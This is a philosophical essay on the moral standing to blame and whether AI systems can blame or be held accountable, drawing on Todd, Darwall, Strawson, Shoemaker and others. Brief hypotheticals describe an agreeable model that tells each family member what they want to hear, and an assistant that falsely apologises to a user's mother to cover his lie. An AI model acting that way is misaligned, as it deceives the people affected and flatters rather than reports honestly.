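Someone who deserves blame can still object to the person who blames him. Owen promises his mother that he will visit her care home every Sunday, then misses three Sundays in a row for football. His brother, who has not visited since Christmas, tells him he ought to be ashamed. Owen can agree that he has treated her badly and still reply, "Who are you to say that?" He is disputing his brother's standing to blame, the entitlement to blame a particular person for a particular wrong. He could make the same objection to the AI assistant that keeps his calendar. If it tells him that he has let his mother down, it is right, but it may still lack the standing to blame him.

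### Hypocrisy, complicity and other people's business

Todd's *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019) lists four conditions that philosophers have proposed. The blame must not be hypocritical, the blamer must not be involved in the wrong, the blamer must have good grounds for thinking the target blameworthy, and the wrong must be some of the blamer's business. Owen's brother is a hypocrite, and the friend who bought the football tickets is involved. A neighbour who has only seen Owen's car in the drive on Sundays lacks good grounds, and a stranger who overhears the story on a bus should probably stay out of it.

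Todd thinks that only hypocrisy bears on standing in the basic sense. The stranger may be indignant with Owen as long as she keeps it to herself, so the business condition limits only voicing blame. The neighbour needs more evidence, but no amount of evidence about Owen would give the brother standing to blame him.

G. A. Cohen had treated involvement in a wrong as a separate way of losing standing. Todd replies with an example of two commanders in a Nazi death camp. Each orders a soldier to check the fence and sound the alarm if prisoners are escaping. In both cases the soldier obeys and the prisoners die. One commander believes in the regime, while the other secretly works against it, gave the order to protect his cover, and chose the soldier he thought most likely to show mercy. Both are equally involved, but only the secret opponent can properly condemn the soldier. Todd's explanation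 is that the commander who believes in the regime isn't committed to the values that the act violates. To be committed to a value is to endorse it and be at least somewhat motivated to live up to it.

Todd also imagines three shopkeepers who are furious at a shoplifter. One shoplifts too. Another has set out to shoplift several times, but his car broke down or the shop was shut. The third would like to, but has no car and no suitable shop within walking distance. Their anger seems equally out of place, although only one of them has stolen anything. So a record of similar wrongs matters only as evidence that the blamer lacks commitment, and people can therefore regain standing. A man who abandoned his wife and baby at 25, and later became a devoted husband, may blame a young man who abandons his family, although he can hardly say he doesn't understand how anyone could do it.

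Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue instead that hypocrites are unfairly readier to blame others than themselves, and so implicitly reject the equality of persons, which is what gives people the right to blame. Todd objects that this account would deny standing to people who are merely inconsistent. If a man who answers his emails promptly reproaches only one of two slow colleagues, that colleague can complain that he is unfair, but he has not lost the right to reproach her. Todd admits that he cannot explain why a lack of commitment removes standing, and suspects that it may just be a basic fact. Fritz and Miller think a theory must explain this, because many other moral faults leave a person's standing intact.

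### A critic with no mother to visit

Owen cannot call his assistant a hypocrite for neglecting its own mother, because it has no mother. This doesn't necessarily make it an ideal critic, since the shopkeeper without a car has never done wrong as a driver either. When someone has never had the chance to do a particular wrong, we have to judge his commitment to avoiding it from other things he does.

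The assistant has some relevant conduct of its own. When he asked it to book the match ticket, it may have pointed out the clash with his visit, or it may have booked the ticket without comment. If he asked it to tell his mother, falsely, that the trains were not running, it may have written the message or refused. If it wrote the lie and then reproached him the next day for neglecting her, he would have good reason to doubt that it had any commitment concerning her.

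The assistant might lose its standing to blame Owen just by booking the ticket. Matt King's *Manipulation Arguments and the Standing to Blame* (2015) argues that philosophers have concentrated too much on blamers who are themselves at fault. In an example that Todd quotes, Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant next to an excellent ice cream shop. King thinks Charlie cannot then fairly scold Linus for having ice cream, even if Charlie did nothing wrong. Todd replies that we deny Charlie's standing only because his choice of restaurant suggests that he doesn't care much about the diet. Assistants help with most of what people ask them to do, so if King is right, they may lose standing to criticise much of their users' conduct by innocently helping with it. On Todd's view, an assistant that booked the ticket but reminded Owen of his promise could still reproach him.

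Language models also have a record of following or breaking some norms, particularly those about how to judge and talk about people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested whether models use base rates (how common something is in a group) to judge individuals, and whether they then condemn a person for making the same judgement. An example would be guessing that the man in a photograph is the surgeon because most surgeons are men. People had shown this inconsistency in earlier research, and the models showed it more rigidly. The study also considers the objection that the condemnation is a separate inference by the model rather than hypocrisy. On Todd's account, the inconsistency alone does not settle whether a model has standing to blame, because a model with some motivation to avoid stereotyping would be like the many people who fall short of their own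 standards. A model with no such motivation would have no standing to lecture anyone about stereotyping.

An agreeable model raises a related doubt. It might tell Owen that he deserves a rest at the weekend, then tell his sister an hour later that he is neglecting their mother. On Todd's account, inconsistent blame does not in itself remove standing, but here it suggests that the model adopts the values of whoever is talking to it.

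If the right to blame comes from the equality of persons and the assistant is not a person, it has no such right to lose, so commitment would not help it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of language. It argues that normative standing is a position people confer on one another as they keep track of each other's commitments, rather than a capacity. On its account, AI systems produce outputs for people to assess but do not keep track of anyone's commitments. But if people confer standing, they could presumably confer it on a machine. The argument therefore relies on the claim that machines cannot keep track of commitments, and an assistant that remembers Owen's promise and points out what follows from it does something at least similar.

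### Resentment, indignation and meddling

Owen's mother can resent his absence because he has wronged her. His sister can be indignant on their mother's behalf, but she can resent his absence only if he has wronged her too.

If nobody can wrong a machine, its resentment can never be fitting, but this leaves open whether it could take the position of an indignant third party. When Owen swears at his AI assistant, it has a complaint of its own only if it has interests or a dignity that he has offended. But if he neglects his mother, she has a complaint whatever the assistant's nature. Because the complaint is hers, the neglect is not the assistant's to forgive, and telling Owen that all was forgiven would overstep at least as much as scolding him would.

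Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* (2021), argues that robots always meddle when they blame people. Ho considers robots that behave as well as human beings but have no emotions or consciousness and are not persons. Ho argues that such a robot does not have the same moral reasons as a person in the same situation, because some reasons depend on who is acting. For example, a father has more reason to rescue his drowning daughter than a stranger who swims equally well. If a seven-year-old's obesity endangers his health, his mother may be permitted to make him lose weight when his doctor is not.

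Ho thinks human beings have a reason of this kind towards one another simply because they are human, and calls it "human-relative reason". It comes from the participant attitude. If a woman falls on the stairs and waves a passer-by away, the passer-by still has some reason to show concern and ask again, although her refusal may outweigh it.

This reason can support paternalism, meaning interference with someone against their will for their own good. In Ho's main example, Tom is seriously ill and has decided, after careful thought, to end his life. In one version robots stop him, and in the other a passer-by, Rachel, stops him after failing to talk him out of it. Ho supposes that both interventions are justified but finds Rachel's less awful. She acts out of care, and Tom can meaningfully resent her for overriding him, whereas resenting a robot would be pointless because it has no will. Ho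 interprets a scene in the film *I, Robot* in the same way. A robot saves Detective Spooner from drowning instead of a girl because his chance of survival is 45% and hers is 11%, although he keeps telling it to save her. A human rescuer could have apologised for ignoring him, and he could have forgiven the rescuer.

These examples give people a reason to prefer that a human intervenes, but they less clearly give the human an additional reason to intervene. Tom may find Rachel's interference easier to live with because he can quarrel with her about it afterwards, but that is hardly a reason for her to override his decision.

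Ho's argument about blame begins with a couple quarrelling in a shopping mall over an expensive purchase. If a passer-by tells the husband to listen to his wife, he can reply that it's none of the passer-by's business. But if the couple are shouting, the passer-by can properly object to the noise, because it is inconsiderate to everyone there. Ho thinks a robot on an errand for its owner could not properly object even to the shouting, because nobody can show it disrespect. He concludes there is always a pro tanto reason against using robots to blame people.

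This conclusion does not account for indignation on behalf of others. A deaf man in the same mall does not suffer from the noise either, but if he sees it wake a baby, he may ask the couple to be quiet for the family's sake. A robot could object on the same grounds. Ho could answer that the deaf man has a moral relationship with the couple simply as a fellow person. The argument would then depend on the claim that robots cannot have such relationships, which Ho supports by stipulating that the robots have no emotions.

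A machine can also convey blame on behalf of a person who has standing to blame. If Owen's mother asks the assistant to tell him that she is hurt, he cannot dismiss the message as none of the assistant's business, because it comes from her.

*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) suggests that people become outraged when AI systems occupy roles usually reserved for moral agents. It adds that existing systems cannot correct their judgements unless someone reprograms or retrains them. People would find it hard to tolerate a critic that could not withdraw a mistaken charge. A current language model can withdraw one during a conversation, for example if Owen explains that the home was closed to visitors on two of those Sundays. (It might also do so if he made this up.)

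### Darwall and shared authority

The philosopher Stephen Darwall developed an influential account of moral demands in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone who can stop the pain a reason to do so. Or you could demand that he get off your foot, which gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make the demand. Darwall's argument about this authority runs roughly as follows:

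1. To make a moral demand of someone is to claim the authority to hold him to it.
2. The demand properly addresses him only if he can accept that authority and hold himself to the demand, instead of merely giving way to pressure.
3. When he holds himself to the demand, he exercises the same authority that you claimed.
4. This authority belongs to every member of the moral community.
5. So anyone to whom others can properly address moral demands also has the authority to make them.

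The obvious objection is that one can hold oneself to a rule without having authority over anyone else. A guest at a monastery may keep the rule of silence, but he has no standing to enforce it on the monks. Darwall can reply that the abbot has special authority over the monastery's rules, whereas nobody has such authority over the basic requirements of morality. If the guest can demand of himself that he not steal from the monks, it is hard to see why he can't also demand that they not steal from him.

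Darwall's conclusion would be unwelcome to anyone who wants machines to be accountable to people without having claims on them. It implies that if Owen can properly make a moral demand for honesty on his assistant, the assistant has the authority to demand honesty of him. Owen can avoid this by treating "be honest" as a product specification. But then, if the assistant deceives him, he is responding to a product defect rather than holding the assistant accountable.

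A person can also have authority without being able to use it. A man too timid ever to complain has as much authority to demand good treatment as anyone else. Darwall's argument therefore does not show that an accountable agent must be psychologically able to blame others.

### The reciprocity thesis

A stronger view, which we can call the reciprocity thesis, is that only those able to hold others accountable can be held accountable themselves. Strawson came close to this view. He imagined someone who resents wrongs done to him and feels guilty about wrongs he does, but is never indignant on behalf of anyone else. This person would be a "moral solipsist" who saw himself as the only one with a general claim to other people's regard and the only one who owed regard to everybody. Strawson doubted that such a person was even a conceptual possibility. He wrote that anyone else with some of these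 attitudes and no trace of the rest would be "a moral idiot or a saint", if we can imagine such a person at all.

The saint poses a difficulty for the reciprocity thesis, because we do not regard saints as exempt from accountability. Strawson also traced the connection between the attitudes to common roots in human nature and communities. A machine does not share those roots, so it might more easily have some of the relevant abilities without the others.

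Russell (2004), in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*, provides a fuller argument. R. Jay Wallace's theory allows someone to be fully responsible even if he is incapable of holding anyone responsible, including himself. Russell finds this puzzling and argues against it:

1. An agent is fully responsible only if it can properly appreciate moral considerations and be moved by them.
2. An agent without a capacity for reactive attitudes cannot do this.
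3. To be able to hold oneself and others responsible is to have that capacity.
4. So an agent that cannot hold itself and others responsible is not fully responsible.

Russell supports the second step by comparing two people. Jill cannot feel fear. She is intelligent and can identify dangerous things and predict how others will react to them, but danger never stands out to her as it does to most people. Jack similarly lacks reactive attitudes. He knows the moral rules and avoids the penalties for breaking them. When others blame him, he can see that trouble is coming, but he can't come to share their view of what he did. Most adults can, and Russell thinks this works as a feedback loop that shows them how much a moral consideration matters. He concludes that someone like Jack is "neither fully responsible nor a full participant in the moral community", though he does not put Jack in the same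 category as infants or animals. He thinks this also explains why psychopaths are a difficult case.

Jack has no motive except to avoid trouble, but an agent without reactive attitudes might have others. A carpenter who never felt fear could still fit the guard on his saw to protect his fingers, rather than to satisfy the safety inspector. Similarly, an agent might keep a promise because someone was relying on it, without being prone to guilt or indignation. People who believe machines can be accountable probably have this kind of agent in mind. Russell can still reply that the carpenter will overlook unfamiliar hazards because nothing alarms him. If so, unfeeling machines should do worse with unfamiliar wrongs than with familiar ones, which someone could test.

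Russell's feedback loop also depends mainly on how agents react to their own wrongs. It may show that a responsible agent needs something like guilt, but it does not show that the agent must be capable of anger at anyone else.

The reciprocity thesis need not require emotion. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, observes that holding people responsible depends on being able to give an account of one's actions, ask others for theirs and reject bad accounts. Other animals may retaliate when harmed, but they cannot explain what they object to. Williams suggests that moral ability may partly consist in taking part in practices of holding and taking responsibility. A language model can already ask for an explanation and criticise the answer, at least in words.

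Calhoun's *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons* (2024) bases accountability on the capacity to live up to normative expectations. This plausibly includes understanding normative concepts, noticing what is relevant and governing one's actions accordingly. Because this description does not mention an ability to blame others, it leaves room for an agent that others can hold accountable but that never holds anyone else accountable.

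### A saint, a child and a machine that only accepts blame

Agnes runs a night shelter and is incapable of resentment. When a guest steals her phone, she knows he has wronged her, but she forgives him before he asks. When she leaves the medicine cupboard unlocked, her volunteers rightly blame her. She is accountable even though she cannot resent anyone.

The case is harder if the guest steals another guest's wages and Agnes is just as serene. She cannot forgive that wrong on the victim's behalf. If she could not see that the victim had a complaint, we would begin to doubt whether she understood why she herself should not steal. So an accountable agent probably has to be able to recognise other people's wrongs, but recognising them requires much less than a capacity for resentment. Her mildness may also be bad for the guests, who need somebody at the shelter to stand up for them.

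Six-year-old Leila pushes her brother over, and her father makes her say sorry. A month later her brother knocks down her tower, and she shouts that he has to say sorry too, because she had to. If children enter the moral community gradually, as Strawson thought, Leila's complaint is better evidence of her progress than her apology, because nobody told her to complain and the complaint shows that she thinks the rule applies to everyone. Russell thinks children learn moral norms together with the reactions to breaking them. Even if they do, something that learned the norms in another way might not need the same reactions.

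Suppose Owen's assistant fails to remind him of his mother's birthday. It admits the mistake, explains it and sets two reminders for next year. But its developer has trained it never to criticise users. Owen then lies to his mother, telling her he missed his visits because the assistant deleted them from his calendar, and the assistant apologises to her.

The assistant may know that Owen is lying and keep quiet because of its training. If so, it can hold him accountable but never does. A footman in a great house was in a similar position because his employers could scold him over the silver but would not let him answer back. He was fully accountable, and they wronged him by not letting him hold them accountable in return. Whether the developer wrongs the assistant by training it this way depends on whether anyone can wrong it.

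Or the assistant may accept any blame it receives because it cannot tell a just accusation from an unjust one. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by machines, describes the idea that apologising for a moral violation tests the offender's moral capacity. A machine that apologised to everyone would pass that test whether or not it had that capacity. Owen's mother could check the assistant by accusing it falsely, as Priya might have done with her transcriber, or by seeing whether it recognised the same wrong when someone else did it.

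A one-way practice has some philosophical support. Altehenger and Menges argue that people have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, and Ho argues that there is a pro tanto reason not to use robots to blame people. If both arguments are right, perhaps machines should accept blame but not give it. That would be convenient for Owen, but his mother would still believe the calendar was at fault.

She would also get limited satisfaction from the assistant. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that even if one could morally blame a language model, there may be no way to hold it responsible in any material sense. It adds that if a model makes its choices at the level of generating text, the model can be responsible only for individual pieces of text and not for wider patterns of harm. The assistant could apologise to Owen's mother for one message, but if it had covered for thousands of sons in the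 same way, that apology would not address the wider pattern.

The reverse arrangement, in which someone blames others but cannot be blamed, is familiar from small children. It does little harm there because a small child's complaints don't threaten anyone's job. It would be more serious if Owen's mother's care home used a machine to monitor its staff and reproach those who skipped their rounds. A carer it wrongly accused would want it to answer for the mistake. If it could not, she would do better to treat the reproach as coming from the managers who installed the machine and take her complaint to them.

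## Whether a functional stand-in for indignation would be enough

The machine that monitors the carers might reproach one of them simply because a timer has run out, or because it has a functional stand-in for indignation, an internal state that works much as indignation does in people. To judge whether a stand-in would be enough for moral accountability, we need to know what effects indignation has and whether the feeling adds anything to those effects.

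### What indignation and guilt do

In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) listed the features of guilt and indignation to find out whether companies could be full moral agents. In their account, an indignant person believes that someone is to blame for something bad because it came from that person's ill will or lack of proper regard. She stays focused on the offender's fault and is inclined to express anger, keep her distance or punish him. This inclination weakens if he shows guilt and a willingness to change, and strengthens if he doesn't.

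They add that indignation is not primarily a strategy, and quote an observation by Stephen Darwall. We become less indignant with someone when we learn that he could not have known what he was doing. Learning that confronting him will only provoke him may give us a good reason to keep quiet, but it does not make us less indignant.

Together with Strawson's account of excuses and exemptions, this gives a checklist for indignation and a matching one for guilt:

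| | Indignation | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone has shown disregard for another person | One has shown disregard for someone oneself |
| Excuses | It does not arise, or it fades, if he has an excuse or is exempt | It does not arise, or it fades, if one had an excuse |
| Attention | It keeps the wrong in view when other aims compete | It keeps one's own fault in view when other aims compete |
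| Action | It moves its bearer to confront or sanction him, even at some cost | It moves its bearer to accept blame and make amends, even at some cost |
| Acknowledgement | It seeks an admission from the wrongdoer | It prompts an admission to the person wronged |
| End | It subsides after apology and repair | It eases after one has made amends and changed one's ways |

Guilt complements indignation by moving a wrongdoer to do more or less what an indignant person wants from him. But people often go on feeling guilty long after everyone has forgiven them.

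Suppose a housing association has two repairs desks, one run by Helen and the other by an AI system. Keith, a plumber who works for both, marks one boiler for each desk as repaired without visiting either, and two elderly tenants spend a week in the cold. Helen and the system both ask Keith whether he was ill or mixed up the addresses, but he has no such excuse. Both keep returning to the matter while dozens of other jobs come in. They stop sending him work, although this lengthens their own waiting times, and tell him to admit to the tenants what he did. They start using him again once he has apologised, mended the boilers and paid for the tenants' electric heaters. Helen is furious all week, but we will suppose that the system feels nothing.

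Plenty of software sanctions people without having anything close to a functional stand-in for indignation. A taxi app that suspends drivers when their average rating falls below a threshold treats a driver who insults his passengers the same as one whose passengers were annoyed about roadworks. It responds to the rating, not to a driver's disregard for passengers, so excuses and apologies make no difference.

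Some philosophers would deny that Helen and the system could be alike in all these respects and still differ in feeling. If feeling is just a matter of how an agent's information and motives are organised, a complete stand-in might well be felt, and there would be no question of whether an unfelt one is enough. The comparison is meant for people who think an agent could have the same organisation without the feeling.

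### Guilt in a company

Philosophers discussed reactive attitudes in relation to companies before they discussed them in relation to machines. In 2003 Deborah Tollefsen was among those who argued that if people are justified in resenting a group, this supports treating the group itself as a responsible agent. Groups may also have something like attitudes of their own, for example if their members jointly commit to expressing regret on the group's behalf.

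Björnsson and Hess think that such joint commitments are not enough. A company's employees need not share any commitment of this kind, and there is more to remorse than the behaviour it typically produces, because it also matters what drives the behaviour. Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If full moral agency requires a capacity for guilt and indignation, it does so because of what these emotions do for an agent.
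2. They keep the agent's attention on what matters morally, and they move it to act for that reason and not just to avoid sanctions.
3. A company can have commitments of its own, about what is true, what to pursue and how to act, that differ from those of its members.
4. Structures made up of such commitments can guide and move the company in the same way.
5. So a company can meet whatever requirement of guilt and indignation full moral agency imposes.

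They call the company's states "moral equivalents" of the emotions and leave open whether they are emotions. Everyday examples illustrate the premise about commitments. Employees routinely carry out policies they dislike, and a board may vote for whatever follows from the company's existing aims even if none of its members personally cares for the result.

Their example is Acme, an imaginary manufacturer of industrial chemicals. A competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river, an internal investigation suggests the accusation has merit, and the board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins an expensive assessment of the damage. It also becomes almost too eager to please on other environmental matters. All of this could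 happen even if the employees privately thought the accusation was false. Acme may also be acting from a commitment to make amends whenever it has done harm, even when that is expensive, rather than for publicity.

As LeBar (2019) points out, the argument has to show that the collective itself, not just its members, has these capacities. The example does this fairly well for guilt. The step that reduces the importance of guilt and indignation to what they do is more doubtful. Björnsson and Hess acknowledge that some readers will find the conclusion about companies implausible enough to count as a reason to reject a functional account of moral agency.

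### Shoemaker's reply about remorse

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, angry people boycotted petrol stations that carried BP's name, although BP had sold them years before. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, uses this to illustrate how hard it is to locate the company one is angry with. He is discussing only whether a company can take part in the kind of blame that goes on between people, not fines or lawsuits.

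Michael McKenna argued that an agent must be able to resent others in order to recognise what their resentment demands and respond properly. Björnsson and Hess answer McKenna, and Shoemaker accepts much of their answer. He grants that a company can have an equivalent of guilt, and even of regret, since regretting a decision largely means judging it a poor one and revising how one makes such decisions. But he thinks a company cannot have an equivalent of remorse.

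Shoemaker infers the aim of angry blame from what ends it. Suppose your sister forgets to pass on a message from the hospital. She may admit it, apologise and promise to write messages down in future, but in the psychological research Shoemaker cites, sincere remorse is by far the best predictor of forgiveness. If you discovered she had apologised only because she needed a lift to the airport, you would probably take your forgiveness back.

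Remorse, as he describes it, is a painful recognition of what one did to somebody, seen from that person's point of view. Whereas guilt moves people to repair the damage, remorse makes them go over it again and again. His argument is then roughly this:

1. Angry blame demands remorse.
2. Remorse consists partly in feeling what the wrong was like for the person who suffered it.
3. A company cannot feel anything.
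4. It makes no sense to demand of an agent something that it is incapable of giving.
5. So angry blame directed at a company makes no sense.

In Shoemaker's terms, companies are answerable but not accountable. He thinks people can ask a company for its reasons and protest against its decisions, but in protesting they demand only that the company change what it does.

Gunnar Björnsson objected to Shoemaker's view by imagining that BP replied to everyone who had complained, showed that it understood their outrage, brought in independent experts and held regular meetings about what it should have done differently. If BP was not doing this just to stop the complaints, Björnsson suggested, no one could want anything more from it. Shoemaker replies that these are all decisions and actions, which among human beings are only signs of the emotional acknowledgement that angry blame demands. He adds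 that if he began to suspect that BP was insincere, no further fact about the company could settle the matter.

*Corporate Sincerity* offers an account on which a company is sincere if it intends people to understand its statement as expressing that it values something, and if the way that valuing works in practice guides the statement. Without knowing whether BP feels anything, one could check whether its safety meetings continued after the newspapers lost interest, and whether anybody at them could hold up a profitable project.

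At the end of his article, Shoemaker concedes that sincerity may matter more than feeling. Remorse is convincing partly because it is hard to fake and burdens the person who feels it. A company could set up a response that starts automatically whenever it does wrong and is too expensive to treat as a cost of doing business. He thinks this could give the company a functional equivalent of remorse and make it accountable to some extent.

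This is a large concession, because if an unfeeling arrangement can do even part of what remorse does, then angry blame does not demand only feeling. But the arrangement would have to respond to the company's wrongs and not just to harm. If BP paid out automatically whenever oil reached a beach, regardless of who was at fault, the payments would be no better a substitute for remorse than an insurance payout.

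### From a company to a single AI system

The argument about companies becomes easier in some ways when the agent is a single AI system, because there are no employees whose commitments or guilt could be mistaken for the system's own. A similar problem returns, though, if the system is just carrying out its developer's policy on complaints.

In other ways the argument becomes harder. Acme's board members know what guilt feels like, and Björnsson and Hess suggest that a company can stay alert to moral matters by giving authority to people with a good practical understanding of guilt. They also report Paul Russell's remark that a company's reactions would naturally be deeper if its members were disposed to feel the same way, though they think shallower reactions can still be robust enough. We therefore can't use actual companies to test whether moral sensitivity can survive without feeling,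 because every company can draw on people who feel. The southern repairs desk would have to rely on what it had learned from people's writing.

The owner of an AI system may also have unusual control over its reactions. Suppose Keith complains to the association's manager. If the manager orders Helen to send Keith work, she will probably obey, but she will still think Keith owes the tenants an apology, and he will no doubt hear about it. But the manager might be able to remove the system's reaction by changing a setting.

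Indignation is supposed to persist when it is inconvenient. If a functional stand-in disappears as soon as the system's owner finds it a nuisance, it plays the role of indignation only while the owner permits it. This limit comes from the owner's control over the system, so it would apply even if the system had feelings. A system whose reactions nobody could remove would avoid the limit, but there are obvious reasons not to want machines with permanent grievances.

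### An's argument for artificial reactive attitudes

The philosopher Dong An applies the functional approach directly to AI in *Artificial reactive attitudes* (2025). On the summary in de Ruiter (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, the argument is roughly this:

1. Emotions are to be understood in terms of their functions.
2. AI systems can express reactive attitudes, if emotions are understood in this way.
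3. By expressing them, an AI system becomes part of an exchange of reactive attitudes.
4. People can attribute moral responsibility to those who are part of this exchange.
5. So people can attribute moral responsibility to AI systems.

The opening premise conflicts with what Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, calls the naïve argument, on which emotions require a capacity to feel, machines cannot feel, and so machines cannot have emotions. Vaidya replies that this depends on the emotion. He thinks that rage essentially involves a way of feeling, so a machine could not have it, but that the essential part of anger is a judgement, so a machine with general intelligence could be angry. He defends this by pointing to how people regulate their emotions. Helen, for example, might count to ten, feel perfectly calm and still be angry with Keith.

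Like Agule's account of resentment, that example allows that someone can be angry without feeling angry at every moment, but Helen does feel angry at other times. A judgement alone also seems too little for indignation, as it did for blame. An account that includes attention, action that requires sacrifice, and seeking acknowledgement is more demanding than Vaidya's, and is a better theory of emotion on which to base An's argument.

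An's second premise, about expression, is ambiguous. An actress playing a furious widow expresses anger in one sense, since she shouts and throws a plate, but she isn't angry with the actor she throws it at. A language model can certainly express indignation in this sense. If the premise means only this, the next step fails, because two actors who shout at each other aren't exchanging resentment. If it means that the system shows a state it really has, the step to an exchange is reasonable, but fluent writing isn't enough to establish the premise. One also needs evidence that the system has the state and that the state functions as indignation does.

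It is also doubtful that every participant in the exchange is fully responsible, since small children take part too. And a participant needs both reactions of its own and a will that others can react to. (A defender of An could borrow Antill's view that a will need not be conscious.) The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a system with functional reactive attitudes would meet one of the conditions for being a participant.

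### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Her argument, in outline, is this:

1. Only an agent that is autonomous and can respond to moral reasons is morally accountable.
2. Only a being that can feel is autonomous and can respond to moral reasons.
3. Algorithms cannot feel.
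4. So algorithms are not morally accountable.

Nearly everyone accepts something like the first premise, so the dispute is mostly about the second. Véliz supports the second premise on the grounds that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it.

Unlike Helen, the system has never been cold, so it depends entirely on other people's accounts of being cold when it decides that a week without heating was a serious wrong. The two desks are alike by hypothesis, so the system still notices why the cold was worse for a tenant with arthritis, or why she was more upset about the false entry in the repairs log than about the boiler, and it acts on such things as reliably as Helen does. Without that assumption, one would expect its inexperience to affect its decisions, and it might miss such things.

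Véliz could reply that no unfeeling agent would ever be so like Helen, but that is a fairly risky prediction about where such systems will go wrong. Or she could say that the system acts as the reasons require without understanding them. Understanding would then make no difference to how anyone is treated, and she would need to explain why accountability should depend on it.

Other philosophers deny that understanding requires feeling. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several of them, including Simonelli, whose theory explains understanding in terms of inference and so allows a system to grasp concepts without being sentient. It also describes two people who disagree about what a desire is but agree that only a conscious being can have one. Their disagreement with Simonelli is about consciousness, so better behaviour by machines cannot resolve it.

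### The claim that guilt must hurt

Sepinwall argues that only a being with affect can experience guilt, and that companies are therefore not blameworthy even if they are moral agents. Carlsson's view that guilt is necessarily painful would similarly exclude an unfeeling machine.

Suppose both desks had themselves mistreated the tenants by ignoring their calls for two days, because urgent calls worsen the waiting-time figures. Helen feels awful and sleeps badly. The system keeps the two cases open, and they interrupt its other work whenever a similar call comes in. It tells the tenants what it did, accepts their criticism, and changes how it ranks calls, even though this worsens its figures.

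"Guilt hurts" could mean that guilt feels unpleasant. It could also mean that guilt functions as an unpleasant state, so that the agent tries to avoid it and cannot easily carry on as usual until it has dealt with it. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) uses the term "functional valenced states" for states that play the role of pleasant or unpleasant ones, whether or not anyone consciously experiences them. Researchers can look for such states without first deciding whether the system is conscious.

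Björnsson and Hess deny that a fully fledged moral agent has to find guilt painful. They add that an organisation with the equivalent of guilt would have a disruptive conflict between its new values and its old habits, and that it would want the conflict to end. They think this could satisfy the retributive side of indignation just as well as pain could.

This is persuasive if guilt has to hurt so that the wrongdoer cannot ignore what he did, since the system cannot ignore it either. It is much less persuasive if the people who were wronged want the wrongdoer to suffer. A tenant who heard that the southern desk was in disruptive internal conflict would probably not feel that justice had been done, and she might reasonably worry about her next repair. So anyone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer can keep the objection, but those who doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself, as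 Altehenger and Menges do, have little reason to.

Both forms of the objection are about being held accountable. They do not affect the system's rebuke to Keith, because nobody thinks Helen has to be in pain before she can properly tell him off.

### Demands from someone to whom nothing matters

A more direct objection to unfelt indignation is that a demand is hollow if nothing matters to whoever makes it. Pål-Wallin (2025) argues in *Affective Engagement* that affectivity is indispensable to constructing a world in which things matter. If nothing can matter to a being without affect, the tenants' week in the cold didn't matter to the southern desk, and the desk's demand for an apology was hollow.

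Keith might ask the desk more bluntly, "What's it to you?" Helen could answer that she can't bear to think of an old man sitting in his kitchen in his overcoat. The system could not truthfully say that about its own tenant, Mrs Lunt, but it could say that the cold mattered to her. Helen could have given the same kind of answer, and it is the better one, because Keith owes the tenants an apology however Helen feels.

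The system could not give that answer if it demanded an apology for itself, as Owen's assistant might when he swore at it. An unfelt stand-in for resentment is therefore harder to defend than one for indignation on behalf of someone who can feel.

A critic could reply that the system is then like a solicitor, who can demand payment for a client without caring whether the client ever gets the money, and that the client is the one holding the debtor to account. The comparison would be fair if the system only wrote letters, but it also accepted longer waiting times, which it was trying to keep short, because of how Keith had treated the tenants. Nor had Mrs Lunt instructed it to do anything. Whether her plight therefore mattered to the system depends on whether mattering has to be felt. On Seidman's view, that someone who cares about a thing takes it as a source of reasons, the system could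 count as caring. On Jaworska's it could not, because it never worried about Mrs Lunt and was not relieved when her radiators came on.

Whether a stand-in for indignation ever gives anything up for the person on whose behalf it complains therefore matters more than it might seem to. If it never did, the comparison with the solicitor would be hard to reject.

### Playing the role and producing the words

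Some suspicion of machine indignation is really suspicion of machines that only write indignant sentences. Suppose the association also has a language model that drafts letters on request. If asked, it will write a furious letter to Keith, accusing him of putting his tea break before a pensioner's hot water. Unless its training makes it refuse, it will also write an equally furious letter to a plumber who did nothing wrong.

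Darwall's observation suggests a way to tell a system that plays the role of indignation from one that writes whatever the latest message seems to call for. If we tell the first system that Keith was in hospital all week and someone else used his login, it should stop holding the false entries against him. If we instead tell it only that he takes criticism badly, it may word its message more gently or wait until Monday, but it should still refuse to send him work until he has put things right with the tenants. The second system will probably back down in both cases.

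Keith's later behaviour provides another test. The stand-in should subside if he apologises gruffly to the tenants and mends the boilers, but not if he sends the desk a charming message about how helpful it has always been and says nothing to them. One could also give the desk a lot of other work and see whether it raised the matter again without a reminder. (How present models behave in such tests is a separate question.) Passing a single test would prove little, because a system may have learned what people expect in well-known situations. Passing many, including some in unfamiliar situations where backing down would be easier, would be much better evidence.

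The words are still part of the role. If the southern desk had quietly stopped sending Keith jobs, he might have blamed the time of year. The desk would have sanctioned him without seeking acknowledgement, and he would have had no chance to explain himself or apologise.

If a system does play the role, the charge of insincerity is much weaker. What the southern desk writes to Keith matches how it treats him, and the same concern for the tenants guides both, which is roughly what *Corporate Sincerity* requires of a company. Véliz's objection remains, but the system's conduct no longer supports it, so it has to rest on the claim that understanding requires consciousness.

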